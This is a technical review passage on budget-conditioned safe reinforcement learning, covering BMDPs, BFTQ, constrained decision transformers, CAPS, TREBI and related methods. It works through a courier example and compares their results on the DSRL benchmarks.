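Randomising makes V_t a concave, nondecreasing, piecewise linear function of β, so the algorithm only has to store its corner points. For each action, the algorithm collects the line segments of all the next states' value functions and sorts them by slope, which is the extra reward per unit of budget. It then spends the budget on the steepest segments first. Finally, it pools the corner points of all the actions and keeps those on the upper edge of their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them.

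In the earlier example, the two districts are equally likely, and the fast route earns 10 in the first and 20 in the second. The courier now starts from a depot. With one trip left and no discounting, a budget b between 0 and 1 gives a value of 4 + 6b in the first district and 4 + 16b in the second. The second has the steeper slope, so it gets its full budget of 1 before the first gets any. This uses only 0.5 of the depot's budget, because the courier goes to the second district half the time. The depot's value therefore rises from 4 at β = 0 to 12 at β = 0.5, and then more slowly to 15 at β = 1.

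The number of corner points can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In a 15-state advertising model with 50 steps, the exact solution had an average of 3,066 segments per state and took 1,055 seconds to compute. For the first 45 rounds, Boutilier and Lu then pruned points that barely affected the function, and they computed only the last five rounds exactly. This took 29 seconds, and the largest error was 0.21, at a point where the value was about 59. They also solved a model with 451,582 states, built from a large advertiser's records, but only with heavy pruning.

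### Assigned budgets and leftover budgets

To earn the planned reward, the agent has to follow the budgets the plan assigned, even when they differ from what is left of the original budget. A courier who leaves the depot with β = 0.5 gets a budget of 0 in the first district and 1 in the second, although 0.5 is left in both cases.

Boutilier and Lu also simulated a policy that uses only what is left of each customer's own budget, so each run stays within its budget. With 1,000 customers and a total budget of 5,000, this policy earned a reward of 5,270, about a third of the 15,692 earned by the optimal BMDP policy.

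However, the BMDP policy's spending varied widely. When the average budget was 10 per customer, the standard deviation was about 15, and roughly a third of customers cost more than 10. Total spending exceeded the overall budget in 13 of 30 simulations, by up to 11.7%. Redividing the remaining money among the customers after every step kept the total within budget in all 100 trials, with almost no loss of reward. On the largest model, the same reallocation reduced the reward from 113,358 to 99,236 at the tighter of two budgets.

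### Making the budget part of the state

This method needs the transition probabilities and a separate function for every state. It also has to list and sort the possible next states, which is impossible when they include every position and speed of the cars on a road. Carrara and colleagues therefore extend the state to (s, β), where β is the current budget, and the action to (a, β′), where β′ is the budget the agent chooses for the next state. The environment moves from s to s′ as usual, and the new extended state is (s′, β′).

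Their action-value function Q has two components. Q_r(s, a, β′) is the expected reward from taking action a and then continuing with budget β′, and Q_c(s, a, β′) is the expected cost. The budgeted Bellman operator T updates both together:

(TQ)(s, a, β′) = ( r(s, a), c(s, a) ) + γ E Q(s′, a″, β″).

The average is over the next state s′ and over the pair (a″, β″) that a greedy rule picks in s′ with budget β′. This rule chooses the probability distribution over pairs that maximises the expected Q_r while keeping the expected Q_c at or below the budget, rather than taking the single action with the highest value. If several solutions give the same expected reward, it picks the one with the lowest expected cost.

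### The greedy step on the convex hull

This is a CMDP with a single step, so the solution needs to mix at most two pairs. Carrara and colleagues find them geometrically:

1. Plot every pair (a, β′) as a point, with its cost Q_c on the horizontal axis and its reward Q_r on the vertical axis.
2. Find the cheapest point with the highest reward, and discard every point that costs more.
3. Keep the points on the upper edge of the convex hull of the rest.
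4. Find the two neighbours on this edge whose costs q₁ and q₂ satisfy q₁ ≤ β < q₂. Choose the second with probability (β − q₁)/(q₂ − q₁) and the first otherwise.

If the budget covers the most expensive point on the edge, the agent takes that point.

For the courier with one trip, the slow route is the point (0, 4) and the fast route is (1, 10). At β = 0.25, the rule takes the fast route with probability 0.25. If the operator changes β to 0.6, the probability becomes 0.6 and the expected reward rises to 7.6, with no further training. A third route with a cost of 0.5 and a reward of 8 would lie above the line between the other two, so at β = 0.25 the courier would choose between it and the slow route with equal probability, for an expected reward of 6. If the third route's reward were 6.5, it would lie below the line and the courier would never use it.

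The calculation is the same as for a mixture of stored policies, but it applies to the actions available in the current state, so it also works during an episode. In the method Carrara and colleagues published at NeurIPS, the user supplies the first budget and the policy picks a new one at every step. The policy has to choose these later budgets so that the expected cost stays within the first. The user can also overwrite the budget at any step, but the new value caps only the expected cost from that point on.

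The same reviewer rightly doubted a comment in the pseudocode that the budget is "always respected". If every point has a cost above β, the search for two neighbours fails, and the printed procedure selects the action with the highest reward, whatever its cost. The theory excludes this case by assuming a feasible budget, but it can still arise in practice because a neural network can easily estimate a small positive cost for an action whose true cost is zero. When the search fails this way, an implementation should choose the lowest-cost action.

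### One budget for every next state

Boutilier and Lu give each next state its own budget, whereas Carrara and colleagues choose a single β′ before the next state is known. Under a single β′, the courier's districts must share one budget, which lowers the depot's value to 4 + 11β. Randomising between several values of β′ doesn't help, because the draw also happens before the courier learns the district.

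| Budget at the depot | Reward with separate budgets | Reward with one shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 6.75 |
| 0.50 | 12 | 9.5 |
| 0.75 | 13.5 | 12.25 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |

The example contradicts the paper's main theorem, which states that the optimal Q is a fixed point of T and that the greedy rule is therefore optimal. The paper defines a policy as admissible if its expected cost from the current state is within the current budget. The policy "slow in the first district, fast in the second" meets this condition at β = 0.5 and earns 12, but the greedy rule earns 9.5. The proof also requires the rest of the plan to stay within β′ from every next state, which is not part of the definition.

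The theorem's conclusion holds when each action leads to only one next state. With random transitions, the policy still keeps its expected cost within the budget if Q is accurate, but its expected reward may be lower than the CMDP optimum. Passing on a fixed penalty per unit of cost instead of a budget would give the right split at the depot, since any penalty between 6 and 16 makes the fast route worthwhile only in the second district. However, a fixed penalty would not settle ties.

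### Budgeted fitted Q

Budgeted fitted Q (BFTQ) extends fitted Q iteration, the series of regressions that Le and colleagues used for their batch algorithm. A single network takes the state and the next budget β′ and predicts Q_r and Q_c for every action. The budget first passes through its own layer, because a single number could otherwise have little influence beside a long description of the state.

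Each record contains s, a, β′, the reward, the cost and s′. In each round, the algorithm applies the hull rule at s′ with budget β′, using the previous network's predictions. If the rule mixes two points with probabilities 1 − p and p, the regression targets are

y_r = r + γ( (1 − p) q_r1 + p q_r2 ) and y_c = c + γ( (1 − p) q_c1 + p q_c2 ).

Building these hulls is the main computational burden. The driving task has five manoeuvres and the algorithm tries 101 budgets, so each record needs 505 points, and a round of 10,000 records needs about 5 million. Carrara and colleagues spread this work over several processors.

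BFTQ trains on a batch that the agent gathers by acting in the environment. An agent that explores only for reward will mostly visit states where a high budget is useful, and will learn little about how to behave with a low one. Carrara and colleagues therefore draw the starting budget for each episode uniformly from the whole range. At each step, the agent either follows its current greedy policy or samples a random action and next budget from a distribution whose average next budget is at most the current one. They retrain the policy after collecting each part of the batch.

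In the recorded data, the states that the agent visits matter more than the budgets. The environment's response does not depend on the budget β′, so a designer could pair one recorded transition with many budgets. But relabelling cannot add transitions from states that only a cautious agent would reach.

### Convergence

The ordinary Bellman operator is a contraction. Applying it to any two estimates of Q shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to the same answer from any starting point. Carrara and colleagues prove that T is not a contraction if there are at least two actions. Suppose one action has a reward of 1/γ and a cost of ε, while the other has neither reward nor cost. With a budget of ε, the agent takes the first. If both cost estimates rise by ε, only the second is within the budget, and the discounted reward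 falls by 1, however small ε is.

Carrara and colleagues still observed convergence in their experiments. They conjectured that T is a contraction on estimates where reward changes slowly with cost, meaning that for any two choices in the same state, the difference in Q_r is at most L times the difference in Q_c, with L < 1/γ − 1. At γ = 0.9 this limit is 0.11, but the courier's slope is 6, so the condition fails there.

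*Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Behavioural Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Leurent, 2020), a thesis by one of the paper's two lead authors, corrects a reversed inequality in the definition of feasible budgets and presents the conjecture as a theorem. It also warns that the algorithm could diverge if the slope is too steep. But the slope depends on the units of reward. Dividing every reward by 100 makes the slope 100 times smaller without changing any choice the exact algorithm makes, so steepness alone can't determine whether the algorithm converges.

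The theorem is also false as stated. Suppose that two estimates both give the fast route a cost of 1 and the slow route a cost and reward of 0, but one gives the fast route a reward of 0.01 and the other a reward of −0.01. The estimates differ by at most 0.02, and their slopes are well below the limit of 0.11. With a budget of 1, the agent takes the fast route under the first estimate and the slow one under the second, so at γ = 0.9 the predicted costs differ by 0.9 after one update. In this example the agent doesn't need its whole budget, a case that the proof sketch in the 2019 paper left open.

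The conjecture could not explain all the observed convergence, because two of the three experiments used γ = 1, where the condition would require L to be negative. Convergence on the dialogue task has a simpler explanation. A dialogue has at most ten turns and the state includes the turn number, so exact updates would get the last turn right in the first round, the turn before it in the second, and so on. Convergence on such a task is weak evidence of convergence on tasks with no fixed end.

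### Corridors, dialogue and driving

The first experiment tested the exploration scheme in a small maze with two corridors. One offered high rewards and high costs, the other low rewards and no cost. The best reward in each was at the far end. An agent that explored only for reward gathered most of its 5,000 transitions in the risky corridor, and a BFTQ policy trained on this data did badly at low budgets. With budget sampling, the data covered both corridors and the policy performed well across the full range of budgets.

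The other two experiments compared one BFTQ policy with the baseline grid of ten fixed-penalty policies, trained by ordinary fitted Q iteration. On both the form-filling dialogue and the two-lane road, BFTQ's trade-off between reward and cost was almost as good as the baseline's, and its results varied less between random seeds. BFTQ uses one budget for all the next states, which may explain some of the gap, since both tasks have random transitions.

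The behaviour changed sensibly with the budget. In a sample dialogue with β = 0, the system never asked the user to type, kept repeating the question whose answer it had understood least well, and ran out of turns. With β = 0.5, it asked for typed answers three times, and the user hung up at the third request. In the driving task, the car stayed in its lane at β = 0. At β = 0.2, it sometimes overtook and then quickly returned to its lane, and at β = 1, it immediately moved into the opposite lane and drove as fast as it could.

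Training one BFTQ model instead of ten baseline policies doesn't always take less computation. On the dialogue task, the listed settings give BFTQ and each baseline policy the same number of passes over the data, so BFTQ needed a tenth of the baselines' total. On the driving task, BFTQ made 5,000 passes in each of 15 rounds, or 75,000, while each baseline policy made 400 per round, or 60,000 for all ten. BFTQ also used a larger network and had to compute the hulls. Its clearer advantage is that it doesn't need extra simulations to find which penalty gives which cost.

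That advantage depends on the policy keeping to the budget it receives. The policy did so on the dialogue task, but on the driving task a budget of 0 still produced an expected cost of about 0.1. Without discounting, this is 1.5 seconds of a 15-second episode in the opposite lane. Carrara and colleagues attribute the excess to underestimated costs, which result from learning from samples and from the network's approximation errors. The hull rule probably makes this worse because it favours actions with underestimated costs, as policies trained with a cost critic do.

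Discounting also changes what the budget means in the driving task, where the budget is meant to cap the share of time the car spends in the opposite lane. Carrara and colleagues trained with γ = 0.9, so if the car makes one decision per second, spending the whole episode in that lane has a discounted cost of only 0.53.

A designer could compensate by measuring the real cost at several budgets and entering a lower budget, but this would require the simulations that BFTQ was supposed to make unnecessary. It also wouldn't work for a designer who wants a cost of 0, because there is no lower budget to enter.

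## Neural policies that accept a new threshold at execution time

BFTQ trains one network for a range of budgets, but it gathers its own data by exploring and builds convex hulls for every record. Most later methods learn from a fixed dataset and don't need the hulls. They use the budget β as a target for the network to match, a test on each action, a limit on planned trajectories or part of the state.

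### Sequence models with a target cost

The constrained decision transformer (CDT), which Liu and others introduced in 2023, treats control as prediction. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next action from the most recent states and actions. For each step of a recorded episode, the network also receives the total reward and cost over the rest of the episode. It therefore learns which actions tend to precede a given combination of future reward and cost, without estimating value functions.

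At execution time, the user enters a target reward and a target cost. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost just received from these targets, so they refer to the rest of the episode. The user can change the budget partway through by overwriting the target cost.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive the policy that CDT would learn from unlimited data. If F is the pair of targets and π_b the behaviour policy, it is

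π(a | s, F) = π_b(a | s) · P(F | s, a) / P(F | s),

where P(F | s) is the probability that an episode of the behaviour policy has exactly these totals from state s onwards. CDT copies the behaviour policy but favours actions that often led to the target.

Suppose a courier makes four trips a day and the recorded courier went fast on each with probability 1/2. As before, a fast trip earns 10 and costs 1, and a slow trip earns 4 and costs nothing. With a target reward of 22 and a target cost of 1, the formula gives a probability of 1/4 for going fast on the first trip. If the courier does go fast, the target cost drops to 0 and the other three trips are slow. If not, the probability rises to 1/3 on the second trip and keeps rising until the courier goes fast, so every day has exactly one fast trip.

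This works because a quarter of the recorded days had these totals. But users typically set the target reward to the highest return in the dataset and the target cost to the threshold, as Wachi and colleagues describe. For the courier, that means asking for a reward of 40 at a cost of 1, which is impossible. The formula then divides zero by zero, and the network's behaviour depends on how it extrapolates.

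Lucky trips in the records can mislead CDT, as they mislead BC-Safe. Suppose again that a route costs 10 on one trip in ten and nothing otherwise. If the user asks for that route's reward at a cost of 0, CDT takes the route, because nine out of ten recorded trips on it match the target.

Bai and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that each step follows a deterministic rule except with a small probability ε. They also assume that recorded episodes hit the target with probability at least α from every starting state. For episodes of H steps, the expected reward then falls short of its target by at most a constant times

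ε (1/α + 2) H².

If the environment is fully deterministic, the bound is zero. With ε = 0.001, α = 0.01, H = 100 and a constant of 1, the bound is 1,020, although the total cost of an episode can't exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1. The theorem gives the same bound for cost, but in the wrong direction, since it limits how far the cost can fall below the target instead of how far it can exceed it. The proof seems to work for overruns as well, because its steps also hold for absolute differences.

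Their own method, RCDT, adds three terms to CDT's training. It gives each recorded episode with total reward R and total cost C the weight

e^(aR) / (1 + e^(b(C − c_ref))),

so episodes with high reward and a cost below the reference level c_ref count for more. A reward critic pulls the policy towards valuable actions, and a cost critic adds a penalty with a multiplier λ. The multiplier follows the ordinary update, rising when the estimated cost is above a level that the designer sets for each dataset.

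Training therefore depends on a fixed threshold again, although the user can still enter any target cost afterwards. The penalty discourages costly actions even when the user's target would allow them, and the weights reduce the influence of the high-cost episodes that the policy would draw on under a high target. In a test on three running robots, removing the penalty raised the cost on all three and left the reward unchanged. But every version of the transformer in that test, including plain CDT, was within the limit, so the test does not show that the penalty makes an unsafe policy safe.

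### Switching between trained policies

Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS) is the method of Chemingui and colleagues that switches between a reward-maximising policy and a cost-minimising one. It uses no threshold during training. The batch algorithm that trains the two policies also produces a function Q_r that estimates future reward and a function Q_c that estimates future cost. At each step, CAPS then chooses an action as follows:

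1. Ask both policies for an action.
2. Keep the actions for which Q_c(s, a) plus the cost already incurred is at most β.
3. Take the remaining action with the highest Q_r. If there are none left, take the action with the lowest Q_c.

Q_c is the expected cost of taking this action and then following the cost-minimising policy. An action therefore passes the test if the agent can take it and still stay within the budget, on average, by being as careful as possible afterwards. CAPS can also include policies trained on weighted mixtures of reward and cost. Four policies did better than two in the experiments, but eight brought little further improvement. Chemingui and colleagues recommend two because then there are no weights to choose.

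The selection step can use up the budget too early because Q_r does not account for the budget. Suppose the courier has two trips and a budget of 1, and the fast route earns 10 on the first trip and 20 on the second. CAPS takes the fast route on the first trip, since one fast trip fits the budget, and then has to take the slow route on the second. It earns 14, but would earn 24 if it saved the budget for the second trip.

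Their safety theorem assumes that Q_c is exact. Let V_c(s) be the lowest expected future cost from state s, and let ε now be the largest difference in V_c between two states that can follow the same action. With T − t steps left, the expected future cost is at most

max( V_c(s), β − cost so far ) + (T − t) ε.

CAPS keeps to the budget whenever possible in a deterministic environment, where ε is zero. In a random environment, small differences add up, so with 1,000 steps left and ε = 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 100 over the budget.

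The two policies share most of one network, which improved the overall results but raised the cost of the cost-minimising policy. On the CarGoal task, with one of the two batch algorithms tested, that policy's cost per episode rose from about 10 with its own network to about 15 with a shared one. With the other algorithm, it rose from nearly 0 to about 20. A fallback policy that costs 15 or 20 can't keep the agent within a budget of 10.

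### Planning within the current budget

Trajectory-based real-time budget inference (TREBI), the method of Lin and colleagues, trains a diffusion model on whole recorded trajectories and applies the budget only when it plans. To choose an action, it generates a trajectory from the current state, guiding the model towards high reward and a cost within the budget, and takes the first action. Because it generates all the steps together, small prediction errors don't build up as they do in a model that predicts one step at a time.

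The constraint applies to each trajectory, not to the average. Lin and colleagues look for the distribution of trajectories with the highest expected reward that has no trajectory above the budget and stays within a KL divergence of ε from the recorded distribution p. When a solution exists, it is

q(τ) = p(τ) e^(αR(τ)) / Z if C(τ) ≤ β, and q(τ) = 0 otherwise,

where R(τ) and C(τ) are the trajectory's reward and cost, α is a constant that depends on ε and β, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The planner removes every trajectory that is too expensive and shifts probability towards the most rewarding of the rest.

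A solution exists if the recorded trajectories stay within the budget with probability at least e^(−ε). Lin and colleagues call this condition mild, and it is for the four-trip courier. Five of the 16 possible days have at most one fast trip, so a budget of 1 requires an ε of about 1.16. But for a courier with 20 trips and a budget of 0, only about one recorded day in a million qualifies, so ε has to be nearly 14. The planner would have to imitate days that the dataset almost certainly doesn't include.

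The strict guarantee also applies to planned trajectories, which may differ from the actual ones. For the route that incurs a cost of 10 on one trip in ten, the planner can discard the trips that incur this cost and plan one with no cost, but the real trip still has a one-in-ten chance of incurring it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that optimising over trajectories is equivalent to optimising a policy only when the environment is deterministic. They report that TREBI outperformed existing batch methods in simulation and on a large advertising application.

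### Actor-critics with a budget as input

In a conditioned actor-critic method, the policy and the critics take β as an extra input. The one-trip courier then has to learn the function p(β) = β instead of the single number p = 0.25.

The best-known online example is constraint-conditioned policy optimization (CCPO), which Yao and others published in 2023. According to Wachi and colleagues, one component of CCPO estimates values under thresholds absent from training, and another builds arbitrary thresholds into the policy update. The constraint-conditioned actor-critic (CCAC), which Guo, Zhou and others published in 2025, learns from a fixed dataset. It models how the distribution of states and actions depends on the threshold, and uses this model to handle actions missing from the data.

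CCAC performed poorly in another group's tests. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, found that its cost averaged 3.18 times the permitted level across 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On nine driving tasks it used only 7% of the permitted cost, but its normalised reward was −0.06, so it hardly drove. They were testing a rival method, and they don't explain the failures.

### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

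A policy that receives the original budget throughout an episode has no information about how much of it is left. Sauté RL, which Sootla and others introduced in 2022, adds the remaining budget to the state. It is an online method that aims for almost surely safe behaviour, meaning that the cost of a run stays within the budget with probability one.

This is a stricter requirement than J_c ≤ β. When the remaining budget may never fall below zero, a cheap run can't make up for an expensive one. How much reward this loses depends on the costs:

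| Courier's task | Budget | Best reward if the average must fit | Best reward if every run must fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trip | 0.25 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Four trips | 1 | 22 | 22 |
| Four trips | 1.5 | 25 | 22 |

With four trips and a budget of 1, the courier loses nothing under the strict requirement, because one fast trip uses the whole budget. With a budget of 1.5, half a unit goes unused. Random costs make the loss larger. The route that costs 10 on one trip in ten has an expected cost of 1, but a courier who must never exceed the budget can't take it when less than 10 of the budget is left.

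Brahmanage and Kumar track the budget in a batch method, budget-conditioned reachability. They first ignore reward and learn the lowest expected future cost, V_c(s) from a state and Q_c(s, a) after an action. An action is permitted if Q_c(s, a) ≤ β. The simplest rule for the next budget is

β′ = (β − c) / γ,

the remaining discounted budget. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy satisfies the cap exactly when it takes only permitted actions under this rule.

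With random transitions, the rule can leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose a shortcut has no immediate cost, but half the time it leads to a street where the courier can't avoid a cost of 2, and otherwise there is no further cost. Without discounting, the lowest expected cost of the shortcut is 1, so a budget of 1 permits it. If the courier then reaches the bad street, it has a budget of 1 but needs 2.

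Brahmanage and Kumar therefore propose a "soft" update for random environments:

β′ = V_c(s′) + ( β − Q_c(s, a) ) / γ.

The budget at each next state is the lowest expected cost achievable from there, plus any slack the action left. After the shortcut, the budget becomes 2 on the bad street and 0 on the good one, which averages 1. If Q_c is exact, the starting budget is feasible and the policy takes only permitted actions, its expected cost provably stays within the original budget. However, β no longer equals the unused part of that budget. It can rise during an episode, as it does here, and a single run may exceed the original budget.

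The soft update satisfies the constraint on average but gives up some of the reward that averaging allows. Because every action has to pass the test, the one-trip courier with β = 0.25 can never go fast. Giving every next state the same slack adds to the loss. In the example with the depot and two districts, a budget of 0.5 stays 0.5 in both districts, too little for a fast trip, which costs 1. The courier earns 4, compared with 9.5 under BFTQ's hull rule and 12 at the optimum. A designer who needs to meet the constraint only on average could recover part of the loss by drawing the starting budget at random. If the one-trip courier's budget is 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, it earns the full 5.5.

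Training reuses every recorded transition with many budgets. Each time, the algorithm draws β uniformly between Q_c(s, a) and the largest possible cost, computes β′ and treats (s, β) as the state in an ordinary batch algorithm. A transition with a high Q_c appears only with high budgets, so the policy for a low budget learns from fewer records. At execution time, the program doesn't check that the policy's actions are permitted. Brahmanage and Kumar rely on the batch algorithm to stay close to the permitted actions it trained on, and they found that no extra penalty was necessary. Their theorem assumes that every action is permitted, so it doesn't cover a network that sometimes chooses a forbidden one.

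### A limit on each action

A separate program can also apply the budget to a policy that has no information about it. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left and uses the result as a limit on the cost of the next action. The limit is lower in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the policy proposes an action above the limit, the program replaces it with a safer one.

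For the courier with four trips and a budget of 1, the limits are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so only the last trip can be fast. CAPS uses the budget as early as it can, while this rule saves it for the end. If the second of two trips is the more valuable one, the rule earns the optimal 24 and CAPS earns 14. If the first is more valuable, the results are reversed. Neither method compares the value of using the budget now with that of using it later.

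Tomashevskiy proves that the total cost stays within the budget if the limits add up to no more than the budget, apart from a small numerical tolerance. The theorem doesn't apply to the courier example, where the limits add up to 2.08. The remaining budget still can't fall below zero, because no action may cost more than the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left.

Both arguments hold only if a safe enough alternative is available at every step, which is a strong assumption for a car. The rule checks only the cost of the next action, so it could allow a low-cost manoeuvre that leaves the car unable to avoid a collision two seconds later. The Q_c test in CAPS also takes later costs into account, to the extent that its estimate is accurate.

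In four simulated driving environments with varying traffic, the rule reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The experiment compared the rule only with the same policy without a filter. A filter with a fixed limit might have done as well, so the experiment doesn't show that linking the limit to the budget helps.

### Results on the DSRL tasks

Three groups tested their methods on the DSRL datasets at thresholds of 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 10, 20 and 40 for the others. Each trained one policy per dataset and random seed and used it at all three thresholds. They averaged the normalised cost over the three thresholds and counted a task as safe if the average was at most 1.

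| Method | Tests by | Seeds | Tasks solved safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Chemingui and colleagues | 3 | 19 of 38 |
| CDT | Bai and colleagues | 5 | 23 of 34 |
| CAPS | Chemingui and colleagues | 3 | 34 of 38 |
| RCDT | Bai and colleagues | 5 | 29 of 34 |
| Budget-conditioned reachability | Brahmanage and Kumar | 3 | 38 of 38 |

CAPS uses no threshold in training, and RCDT uses only fixed reference levels, so these tests mostly measure behaviour at thresholds that played no part in training. They are a weaker test of whether a policy adapts, because they average the normalised costs across thresholds. A policy that ignores its budget and always incurs a cost of 17 would have normalised costs of 1.7, 0.85 and 0.43 at thresholds of 10, 20 and 40, and the average of 0.99 would count as safe. In the runs by Chemingui and colleagues, behaviour cloning, which copies the records and has no budget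 input, passed on ten of the 38 tasks.

Results at separate thresholds are more informative. Chemingui and colleagues also counted the safe tasks at six pairs of limits, using CAPS with two different batch algorithms, IQL and SAC+BC:

| Limit for Safety-Gymnasium | Limit for other tasks | CAPS (IQL) | CAPS (SAC+BC) | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 | 10 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
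| 30 | 15 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 40 | 20 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
| 80 | 40 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

CAPS with IQL, the version that was safe on 34 of 38 tasks by the averaged measure, was safe on fewer than half at the tightest limits. Chemingui and colleagues point out that the benchmark's designers intended higher limits, but a user who has just lowered the budget would need the policy to respond under these conditions. The less cautious shared fallback may explain part of the drop.

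The perfect score for budget-conditioned reachability is also based on average costs. On one navigation task, PointButton1, its normalised cost was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some episodes or runs must have been far over the limit. Among methods that accept different budgets, it earned the highest reward of any safe method on 16 of the 38 tasks. Five of RCDT's 29 safe results were just under the limit, at 0.98 or 0.99, and Bai and colleagues' table doesn't show how much the results varied between seeds.

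Scores for the same method can differ greatly between papers. On the MediumDense driving task, CDT's normalised cost was 0.29 in Chemingui and colleagues' runs, 2.41 in Brahmanage and Kumar's and 2.51 in Bai and colleagues'. CAPS was more consistent. It failed on four tasks in its own paper. Three of those tasks appear in Brahmanage and Kumar's table, and CAPS failed on all three there too.

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained policies on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. Each policy earned a reward for reaching its destination and incurred a cost for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. In congested scenarios, the recorded captains had a close-encounter rate of 30%. Budget-conditioned reachability had a rate of 26% and reached the destination 88% of the time, while CAPS had a rate of 23% and reached it 73% of the time. CCAC had the lowest rate, 11%, but never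 reached the destination. These results come from a simulator in which the other ships replay their recorded routes and can't react to the policy.

### Rare budgets

A single policy for many budgets has to divide its training data among them. Bai and colleagues measured the effect of having less data by removing recorded episodes. When they kept only the 60% of Hopper episodes with the lowest reward, RCDT's normalised reward fell from 0.80 to 0.46 and CDT's from 0.61 to 0.27, though both methods stayed within the cost limit. On HalfCheetah, the same cut raised CDT's normalised cost from 0.04 to 1.64 and RCDT's from 0.08 to 0.75.

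They also kept only the episodes with the highest and lowest rewards. With a tenth of the episodes from each end of the Swimmer dataset, RCDT's cost rose from 0.46 to 0.94 and CDT's from 0.30 to 0.84. On the Walker task, most of the cuts made little difference. The network produces an action for any budget, so a user can't tell from the input alone whether the dataset covers a particular one.

### Requested cost and real cost

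Wachi and colleagues plotted the actual cost of trained CDT policies against the target cost. The policies exceeded the target on one task, stayed far below it on another, and did both on a third, depending on the target's value. The plots all used the highest recorded reward as the target reward, so many of the pairs of target reward and target cost may have been rare or absent in the data.

The errors followed a pattern, however, which PLS uses to correct them. PLS is a method by Wachi and colleagues that combines batch training with cautious trials. If a request for 20 produces an average cost of 26 and a request for 14 produces 20, a user who wants an average cost of 20 should enter 14.

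PLS learns this correction with a Gaussian process, which is suitable only if the error changes smoothly with the target. Let z be the pair of targets, J(z) the pair of expected returns that the policy really achieves, n the number of recorded episodes and H their length. Wachi and colleagues prove that

J(z) = z + (H²/√n) · G(z) + a small bias + terms that shrink faster than 1/√n,

where G is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process. For 1,000 episodes of 200 steps, H²/√n is about 1,265, so the formula alone doesn't make the error small. It supports the use of a Gaussian process to learn the error from measurements. From this, Wachi and colleagues prove that with high probability PLS finds nearly optimal targets while keeping the policy's expected cost within the threshold.

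The result requires several assumptions:

- Transitions, rewards and costs are nearly deterministic.
- The behaviour policy has a positive probability density at the target pair, and the density is bounded and changes little between neighbouring targets.
- The network can closely represent the behaviour policy conditioned on its eventual reward and cost.
- The network's training error behaves like a normal distribution when the dataset is large.

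A user can't check most of these from the dataset. The second also excludes the most ambitious requests, because the dataset may contain no episode that comes close to them.

The calibration applies to the average cost of whole episodes. It can help a user choose a target before an episode starts, but it doesn't show how the policy would respond if the user lowered the target partway through. The actual cost would then depend on the current state and the cost already incurred, and PLS has no measurements for those conditions.
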